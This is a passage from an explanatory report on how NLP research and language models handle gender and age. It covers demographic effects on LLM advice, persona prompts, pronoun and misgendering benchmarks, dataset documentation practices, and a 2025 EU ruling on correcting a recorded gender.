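Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated the test with three other open models and added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset. Average recommended salaries differed between gender groups by on the order of $100. On the yes-or-no questions, no two groups, for any trait, received different answers to more than two questions in 50. Individual conversations had a much larger effect and could change a recommended salary by up to $20,000.

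The two studies also measured yes-or-no answers differently. Kearney and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer, while Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the answer itself. If the probability of "yes" is 62% after one conversation and 58% after another, the first method finds a difference, but a chatbot that always gives its most probable answer says "yes" both times.

The models also seemed to have little information about the users. The researchers asked a more powerful model, Kimi K2.6, to guess each person's traits from one conversation. Its F1 score for gender was 58.6, compared with 49.8 for always choosing the most common gender. For age, it scored 50.5, slightly worse than the 52.8 for always choosing the most common age group. OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT has more information because it also uses the account's history.

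The subject of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's gender or age did. For example, the recommended salary depended more on whether the user had been discussing a job search or travel. Subject is a confounder here, as genre was in the study of blogs. If older people talk about travel more often, they may receive different salary advice even if the model has not inferred their age. That difference would still affect them, but removing age from the model's internal representation of the user would not fix it.

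### Wording, names and stored profiles

The way a person phrases a request can also change the reply. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version had more features that earlier research associates with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was direct and used "I".

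Four models tended to answer the first version in plainer language, most clearly for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies, which the researchers examined in more detail, were also less formal. The complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of GPT-4's replies, so the models were not simply copying the request's style. Adding a woman's or man's name to the request had no effect.

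These results measure how the models respond to a style of writing, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models treat women. A man who writes "maybe we could" would get the same reply, and many women do not write this way. The rewritten requests also combined features that are uncommon in practice. In a large collection of real prompts, only about 5% of full sentences contained a hedge such as "maybe", and fewer than 1% ended in a question such as "isn't it?". Plainer language may improve an email, though it could count against someone in a formal application.

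Some chatbots keep a profile of the user, so a label can enter every later conversation. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) imitated such profiles by placing a line like "User is a Black male" before a request. It compared these labels with first names, dialect and earlier conversations, and found that the choice of cue could change whether a model appeared biased.

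*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found the same problem with age. On questions about government benefits, answers differed significantly between users aged 18–34 and those over 55 when the user's message stated the age, but not when the model had only a name or an earlier conversation. In another set of questions, answers to middle-aged and older users differed significantly in one direction when the age was stated and in the opposite direction when the model was given a real conversation. An audit should therefore use the cue the real system will receive. For example, if a company's chatbot stores age in a profile, testing it with old-fashioned first names will reveal little.

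Labels may affect the content of advice, its tone or neither. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave models 30 career advice requests for each of several identities. The models helped everyone, whatever their age, gender or nationality, but the warmth of the replies varied. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), the advice itself differed. Models more often suggested trusts and comprehensive estate planning to men, and narrower ways of saving tax to women. They also more often directed women towards basic or traditionally feminine skills.

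Women and men may also ask for different things. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulated people following an LLM's advice up to age 60. They accumulated more wealth when the advice was given in response to prompts that men had written. To find out how much of the gap was due to the model, the study also varied the gender and race labels on prompts at random. If only the label changes, any consistent difference in the advice must come from how the model responds to the label.

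### Asking a model to speak for a group

A persona prompt, such as "answer as a 70-year-old woman", reverses author profiling by having the system produce a text from a label. Researchers and companies use such prompts to simulate survey respondents, test products or label data without recruiting people.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared answers from four 2023 LLMs with answers from 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities, including women, men, non-binary people and three generations. For each identity, they collected 100 answers per question from members of the group and from each model. They also asked people outside the group to answer as if they belonged to it.

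For some groups, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than what members said about themselves. On two political questions, the personas of non-binary people were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons, those of Generation Z (aged 18–26 in this study) in 27, and those of women in 26. The researchers compared the same answers from each model in six ways, so the 48 results are not independent. The study found little sign of the problem on tasks such as judging whether a comment was toxic.

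Wang and colleagues attribute this misportrayal to training text not being linked to its writers' identities. A woman writing about immigration rarely begins by saying that she is a woman. The words "a non-binary person" are more likely to appear in text about non-binary people, often written by outsiders. In this case, the absence of labels contributes to the stereotype.

The models also gave a narrower range of answers than members of the groups they portrayed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five possible positions on a question, even in 100 attempts. When speaking as non-binary people, the models often described the same difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. The human participants were more varied, and one used both *he* and *they*.

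Wang and colleagues blame the way LLMs learn to produce the most likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. Suppose 60% of a group would answer "yes" to a question. If a model gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its average error in training is:

−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so the training rewards a model for reproducing the group's mix of opinions. Later training, which teaches a chatbot to give the answers developers want, is a more likely reason for the narrow range in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers also mention this possibility. When they made GPT-4's word choice more random, it began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

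A persona prompt can exaggerate a trait even in a story where it hardly matters. Gaba and colleagues asked ChatGPT for four sets of 40 stories, one set each about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and a "person", on subjects like buying a car or going to college. Misgendering came up as a challenge 13 times in the stories about non-binary people. In one of these stories, the character liked a car's ability to meet different needs, which ChatGPT called "a reflection of their fluid identity". Men were more often providers with career goals. But the stories also had much in common, and in all four sets ChatGPT often described characters with the words "resilience" or "resilient".

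If the aim is only to get a wide range of ideas, a gender or age label is unnecessary. Wang and colleagues obtained answers at least as varied by giving the models star signs or invented descriptions of hobbies, pets and favourite meals. These details cannot replace gender and age labels in a study of what older women think. The experiment did not test gender and age together, and newer models may do better, so anyone using a persona of a 70-year-old woman should compare its answers with those of real women of that age.

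### Gender and age together

Guilbeault and colleagues provide the main evidence on how gender and age stereotypes combine. They examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia, IMDb and YouTube. Women looked or were younger than men in every collection. In IMDb photographs of celebrities whose real ages were known, women were 6.5 years younger on average. US census data, however, show no systematic age difference between working women and men.

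The pattern also appeared in pictures of ordinary occupations, not just in images of celebrities, which may accurately reflect whom the film industry employs. In an experiment, 459 Americans searched online for images of either occupations or unrelated things, such as apples. Those who had chosen a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated the average age of people in it to be 5.5 years lower than those who had chosen a picture of a man did.

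The researchers then had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Each prompt gave only an occupation and a name, and the researchers had matched the female and male names by the age they suggest. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less experience.

ChatGPT next scored the résumés out of 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and men's scores rose by about 0.04 points more per year of age than women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. This small difference could change who ranks first because many scores were close together. Older men scored highest, while young women scored above young men.

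An audit that looks at gender alone can miss a pattern like this, as these invented scores show:

| | Aged 25 | Aged 55 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 96 | 97 | 96.5 |
| Men | 95 | 98 | 96.5 |

The system favors women among younger applicants and men among older ones, but its averages for women and men are equal. Detecting this pattern requires test data with both gender and age labels for each applicant.

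The experiment is limited as evidence about hiring because ChatGPT scored résumés it had made up itself, and the results may differ for real ones. The model is also more than two years old, and the study covered only women and men.

### Testing with more than "he" and "she"

A test set can't reveal errors on cases it leaves out. Suppose a program that rewrites texts uses the wrong pronoun for 4% of people called *he* or *she* and for 40% of people called *they*. A test with only *he* and *she* will show a 4% error rate. Adding *they* to the test helps only if the researchers report the results for *they* separately.

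Cao and Daumé raised this problem for older systems that work out which words refer to the same person. In 2023, a benchmark called MISGENDERED tested LLMs for it. Each item states a person's pronouns and leaves a gap for the model to fill. For example, a model reads that Aamari's pronouns include *xe* and *xem*, then has to put "xem" in the gap in a request to lend Aamari a book. The models tested were right 75.9% of the time for *he* and *she*, 31.0% for *they* and 7.6% for neopronouns such as *xe* and *ze*.

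Tang, Ding and colleagues repeated the test with five models in *Do They Understand Them?* (2025). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over *he* and *she* and over eight sets of neopronouns. For the last column, the prompt also included solved examples.

| Model | *He* and *she* | *They* | Neopronouns | Neopronouns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
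| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92.2 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.9 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.4 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 89.1 |

The two best models practically solved this task. DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably don't reflect a bias against neopronouns, since it did even worse with *he* and *she*. The task format may have caused the low scores, because giving the model examples raised its scores for all the pronouns.

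Tang and colleagues also reversed the task, asking models to choose a person's gender from a sentence with a name and a pronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet chose the expected answer, "male", for only 41.7% of people with a female name and the pronoun *he*. Pronouns do not determine gender, so "non-binary" would also be a reasonable guess, but the test would count it as wrong.

Filling a gap with the correct pronouns right after reading them is easier for a model than using them in ordinary writing. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) collected 640 short texts, such as messages and anecdotes, from 100 English speakers in Ireland, India and the United States. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text as journalism and as humour, then checked whether the rewrites had changed anyone's gender.

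When the original text used *he* or *she*, the models misgendered the person in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used *they* or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered pronoun, usually following the stereotype for the person's name or job. GPT-4o, which had scored 98.2% for *they* in the gap-filling test, changed *they* to *she* when rewriting a message about a Mrs Thompson. The title "Mrs" makes that change understandable, but in another text Gemini called a social worker of unstated gender a "nice lady". A test with only *he* and *she* would have missed most of these changes.

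These tests mainly concern people mentioned in a text, so they don't need labels for its writer. Kotek and colleagues also noticed some mistakes about writers. For example, when someone wrote about a visit to the barber, GPT-4o described the customer as having "his" hair and beard trimmed. Measuring how often such mistakes happen would require texts whose writers had stated their gender.

### Pronouns and stereotypes

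A model that uses people's pronouns correctly may still stereotype them. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, gave each of 22 LLMs seven scores and averaged them into an index. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most accurate at continuing a text with the right pronouns, at 75%, but did poorly on the stereotype test. In that test, models continued sentences such as "My friend likes running", and the researchers counted the pronouns in the continuations. Phi-3, a smaller model, did much better on that test.

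The individual scores need careful reading. The one for pronouns rewards consistency:

score = 1 / (1 + *σ*/*μ*)

Here *μ* is the average accuracy over 11 sets of pronouns and *σ* is the standard deviation. A model that is right 10% of the time for every set gets a perfect 1, because *σ* is zero. A model that is always right for *he*, *she* and *they* but right half the time for the eight neopronouns gets 0.74, although it misgenders far fewer people.

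The stereotype score has a similar problem. It leaves out *they* and compares a model's choices with an equal share for every other pronoun. A model that uses *she* for every nurse and *he* for every mechanic would score about 0.1 out of 1. A model that uses *she* for everyone would get the same score, even though it does not link gender to occupation.

The occupation test covered 80 jobs, half mostly male and half mostly female, and Claude 4 Sonnet used *she* 72% of the time. If both halves produced the same number of pronouns, the model must have used *she* for at least 44% of the people in mostly male jobs, even if it did so for everyone in mostly female ones. Shan and colleagues suggest that developers have overcorrected an earlier preference for *he*. None of the models used a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one.

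## Documenting, sharing and reviewing labelled data

People who download a dataset usually know only what its compilers wrote down about its gender and age labels. If the only description is "gender: M/F", they cannot tell whether the column records sex or gender, whether the writers of the texts chose their own labels, or how the compilers handled people who fitted neither letter.

The table shows a fuller entry, for an invented corpus of emails that 2,000 volunteers had sent to their local councils.

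| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To check whether email-sorting software makes more errors for some genders or age groups |
| Gender question | "What is your gender? Select all that apply." Woman, man, non-binary, another gender (write in), prefer not to say |
| Source | The writers answered for themselves, and nobody filled in missing answers |
| Answers | 1,046 woman only, 871 man only, 31 any other answer or combination |
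| Missing | 38 preferred not to say, 14 skipped the question |
| Merged categories | Of the 31, 19 chose only "non-binary". The other 12 gave seven different answers, so the public totals combine all 31 |
| Age | Year of birth, published in ten-year bands. 23 people gave none |
| Dates | Emails from 2023–2025, answers from March 2026 |
| Permitted uses | Comparing error rates, but not training systems to predict gender or age |
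| Corrections | An address to which volunteers can write |

The compilers could have reduced all this to "gender: M/F" by guessing, from first names, the gender of the 83 people who were not recorded as only a woman or only a man. The file would look more complete because all 2,000 rows would have a letter, but at least 19 would be wrong. Users of the fuller entry can also see in advance that the corpus has too few non-binary writers for a precise comparison.

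### Data statements, datasheets and the ACL checklist

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 as a standard description to accompany language datasets. The current version, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, covers the age and gender of the people who produced the language and, separately, of the annotators. Compilers should list the exact labels or range of values instead of writing "all ages", and state whether people reported the values themselves or somebody estimated them. They should also give the dates of the data, because category definitions change, and state what they do not know.

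When people have not reported their own gender, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend in their guide estimating the group's gender make-up from studies of a larger population, such as surveys of Wikipedia editors, rather than inferring each person's gender from a name. This avoids misgendering individuals, but the people in the dataset may differ from the larger population, and the estimate cannot be used for an audit.

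They also advise compilers to report demographics for the whole dataset and not attach them to individuals. This protects privacy but prevents researchers from comparing error rates between groups. Compilers can protect privacy and still allow these comparisons by publishing the totals and giving individual labels only to approved researchers, much as the MAGES team controls access to its recordings.

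A data statement also includes a summary of 60–100 words, which according to the guide should appear in every paper that discusses or uses the dataset. The summary must cover the dataset's purpose, language varieties and size, but it doesn't have to cover demographics. A warning that the gender labels are binary should therefore go in the summary, or many readers will never see it.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, also in 2018, for data of every kind. A dataset's creators answer questions ranging from why they made it to who will maintain it. If the dataset identifies groups, for example by age or gender, they explain how it identifies them and state how many people are in each. They also list tasks for which the dataset is unsuitable and say whether they will correct labelling errors.

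Data statements and datasheets are voluntary unless a publisher requires them. Authors who submit a paper to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society for NLP, complete its Responsible NLP checklist. According to guidance from ACL Rolling Review, the society's peer review system, question B5 covers the documentation of datasets that authors used or created, including the demographic groups represented. Question D5 covers the basic demographics of annotators. In answering D5, authors should state whether these characteristics were self-reported, which is preferred under the guidance, or inferred, and should justify their choice of categories.

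D5 is in the part of the checklist for studies with annotators or human participants. Authors who reuse an old corpus with inferred gender labels can answer B5 by describing the groups in it, without explaining where the labels came from. ACL 2021's *Ethics Review Questions* covered this case better. They applied to any paper that used identity characteristics as variables. Reviewers had to consider whether people had self-identified and how the categories related to the research question. They also looked for a discussion of the ethics of categorising people.

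Since EMNLP 2025, a major NLP conference, the completed checklists have appeared as appendices to the papers, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains. Readers can now see the answers. In the checklist for *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2026), only the question about limitations has an answer. The rest are blank, including a question about risks that is mandatory for every paper. The paper is a survey of other research, so many of the questions may not apply, but the authors could have answered "N/A" to those.

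### Disclosing the categories or changing them

The checklist requires disclosure but does not require authors to change their categories, so a study with two gender categories can still comply fully. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, and ACL Rolling Review states that a "no" is not grounds for rejection. Editors may reject a paper without review if its authors systematically give neither the information nor a justification, or if they fill in the checklist incorrectly or misleadingly.

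*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) discloses a limitation in its gender labels but does not address it. The researchers compared US labour statistics with how often language models wrote about women in various occupations. They treated gender as binary because the statistics do, and acknowledged that the study therefore cannot show how models represent non-binary people. The lack of non-binary statistics is a sound reason to use binary labels in the comparison, but the researchers could still have counted how often the models wrote about non-binary workers, since that count needs no official figure.

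Disclosure is more informative when it explains what the label means. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), researchers prompted language models with texts resembling children's writing and recorded the gender each model attributed to the imaginary writer. They define "gender" as that attribution, state that they did not measure sex, and use the categories "girl", "boy" and "non-binary". Readers can therefore tell that the labels describe the models' assumptions and not any real child.

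There are good reasons not to require particular categories from all authors. Those who reuse old data cannot offer the original participants more options, and reviewers may not know which questions are safe to ask in another country. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, warn that even a requirement to report demographics should not pressure researchers into collecting sensitive data unnecessarily.

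However, a paper can acknowledge in one sentence that its gender labels are binary, and the next team will still have the same data. Reviewers could reasonably expect all authors to disclose this. They could also expect authors who collect new labels to offer more than two genders or give a specific reason for not doing so, since only these authors can still ask the people being labelled.

### Whether practice has changed

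Devinney and colleagues reviewed two sets of papers, which allows a comparison over time. In mid-2020, they took 126 papers on gender bias from the bibliographies of earlier reviews. In September 2021, they searched for papers from 2020 and 2021 and drew 50 at random. A paper can appear in more than one row of the table.

| How the paper treated gender | First batch (126) | Second batch (50) |
|---|---|---|
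| Considered only men and women | 118 (93.6%) | 41 (82%) |
| Did not clearly define gender, though the methods implied a definition | 62 (49.2%) | 24 (48%) |
| Left gender entirely undefined | 7 (5.6%) | 2 (4%) |
| Claimed or assumed a fundamental difference between women and men | 12 (9.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Went beyond two genders in both theory and method | 1 (0.8%) | 4 (8%) |

The binary share fell by 11.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from just above zero to 23 points. The two batches also came from different kinds of search, which may explain part of the difference. The share of papers without a clear definition hardly changed, at 55% and 52%. Even in the more inclusive papers in the second batch, more than half the time the ideas were hard to put into practice, for instance because there were too few non-binary participants.

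Stańczak and Augenstein surveyed 304 papers available by June 2021 and also concluded that most research treats gender as binary. Their survey covers much of the same period, so it confirms that binary methods were common but does not show a trend. They found that interest in the subject was growing quickly, with 107 publications at ACL venues in 2020, up from 83 in 2019. Yet researchers could still publish new language models without testing them for bias.

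The more recent *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias from ten years of research at four leading venues. Of the 151 that dealt with gender, 138 (91%) considered only two genders, and 114 of those 138 (83%) named this as a limitation. In Devinney and colleagues' review, only about a fifth of the papers in the first batch and a third in the second acknowledged that gender is not binary without reflecting this in their methods. The reviews selected papers differently, so these shares are not directly comparable, but they fit a pattern in which acknowledging the limitation has spread faster than changing methods to address it. Only 39 of the 189 papers studied age bias.

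Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at ACL venues between 2018 and 2025. In 2018–2021, authors reported the annotators' gender for 8 of 766 tasks (1.0%) and their age for 6 (0.8%). In 2022–2025, they reported gender for 157 of 1,901 tasks (8.3%) and age for 138 (7.3%).

The ACL introduced its checklist in 2022, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether it had improved reporting in general. They scored each task by the share of relevant details that its authors had reported, such as pay, training and, for subjective tasks, gender and age. They then fitted a model of this form:

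score = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × after + *d* × (year × after)

Here "after" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards. If years are counted from 2022, *c* is the immediate jump in that year and *d* is the change in the yearly trend. Scores rose slightly in 2022, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and the upward trend then became flatter. Reporting had been improving before 2022, so the checklist may have formalised a habit that was already spreading.

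These figures describe the people who labelled the texts, not those who wrote them, and they do not show which gender categories researchers used. A paper that reports "five women and seven men" is counted the same way as one that offered five gender options. The language model extracted gender information reliably, matching the human consensus on 96.9% of the tasks in a test, though the test included only 64 tasks. Neither this study nor Ghosh and Wilson's pooled count shows whether the binary share has fallen since 2021.

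### Old datasets that remain in use

Many of the researchers whose work Ghosh and Wilson reviewed said they used binary methods because they lacked datasets with other labels. The people who compiled an old dataset can relabel it, add a warning, restrict its licence or withdraw it, and each of these options addresses a different problem.

**Relabelling** can sometimes be as simple as renaming a column. The British National Corpus has a field for authors' sex, which its compilers often had to judge from names. A version of the data that calls this field "gender" would be more accurate with the label "sex, as judged by the compilers". Correcting the values is harder because it requires answers from the people themselves. Running a newer program over their names only replaces one set of guesses with another. Compilers who removed some answers before publication, as Meta did with Fair-Speech's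 non-binary participants, may be able to restore them if they kept the data and the participants agreed to this use. Compilers should keep the old version available to approved researchers, who can then still check earlier results.

**A warning** takes little effort to add and changes how careful users interpret their results. For the Blog Authorship Corpus, one sentence could point out the gaps between its age bands. But a warning leaves the data as they are, and people who got their copy from a colleague or another website may never see it.

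A restricted licence can address misuse, but it does not make a label more accurate. Fair-Speech's licence, for example, bans demographic prediction. Terms added later usually bind only new users. Creative Commons licences, for instance, are irrevocable, so people who already have a copy under one keep their rights to it. In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review asks authors who repackage a dataset to state both the original licence and the new one, which makes it easier to notice when a restriction has been dropped.

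**Withdrawal** is most appropriate when the dataset itself harms identifiable people, for example by publicly listing researchers with wrong genders and former names. It ends official distribution but does not delete other people's copies or change models already trained on the data. It also makes past research harder to check. The documentation should stay online with an explanation of the withdrawal, in line with McMillan-Major and Bender's advice to publish documentation even for datasets that are not public.

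### Correcting a recorded gender

A person whose recorded gender is wrong may have a legal right to have it corrected. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in March 2025 in the *Deldits* case (C-247/23), summarised in its *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025). Hungary had granted an Iranian transgender man refugee status in 2014 on the basis of his transgender identity, supported by medical certificates, but the asylum authority registered him as female. In 2022 he asked for a correction, and the authority refused because he had not proved that he had undergone gender reassignment surgery.

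The court ruled that the GDPR requires the authority to correct inaccurate data about gender identity in a public register, even though Hungarian law has no procedure for recognising a transgender person's gender. The authority may ask for reasonable evidence that the entry is wrong, such as a medical certificate, but may never demand proof of surgery. The court found that such a demand undermines the rights to personal integrity and private life.

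An entry's accuracy depends on why the authority collected it. If the purpose was to identify the person, the entry should apparently reflect his lived gender identity, not the one assigned at birth, though the court left the Hungarian court to check this.

The judgment concerned a public register, so it is less clear how it applies to research datasets. The GDPR's accuracy principle covers personal data in general, but EU countries may limit the right to correction when it would seriously impair scientific research. The label's purpose would also matter. A transgender man listed as female has a strong argument that the entry is wrong if the column records "gender" without explanation, but a weaker one if it explicitly records perceived gender. Compilers who did not record a label's purpose will find it hard to decide on a correction request.

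Copying also makes labels harder to correct. The Hungarian authority keeps one register and can correct it, but a popular dataset may exist in hundreds of copies, some merged into other datasets. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Compilers who allow anonymous downloads cannot inform the recipients because they do not know who they are.

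Documentation does not always help to trace copied data. McMillan-Major and Bender advise compilers to describe only the immediate source of a dataset. If dataset B uses data from A, and C uses data from B, C's documentation names only B. A correction to A will reach C's users only if the compilers of B adopt it and publish a new version. Version numbers help users notice that their copy is out of date, but the models they have already trained will not change.

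Publishing a correction can also expose the person who asked for it. If version 1 lists speaker 481 as female and version 2 as male, anyone who compares the files may conclude that the speaker is transgender. Compilers can largely avoid this by leaving individual gender labels out of the public file and sharing them only with approved users. They then have only one set of labels to correct and a short list of people to inform.
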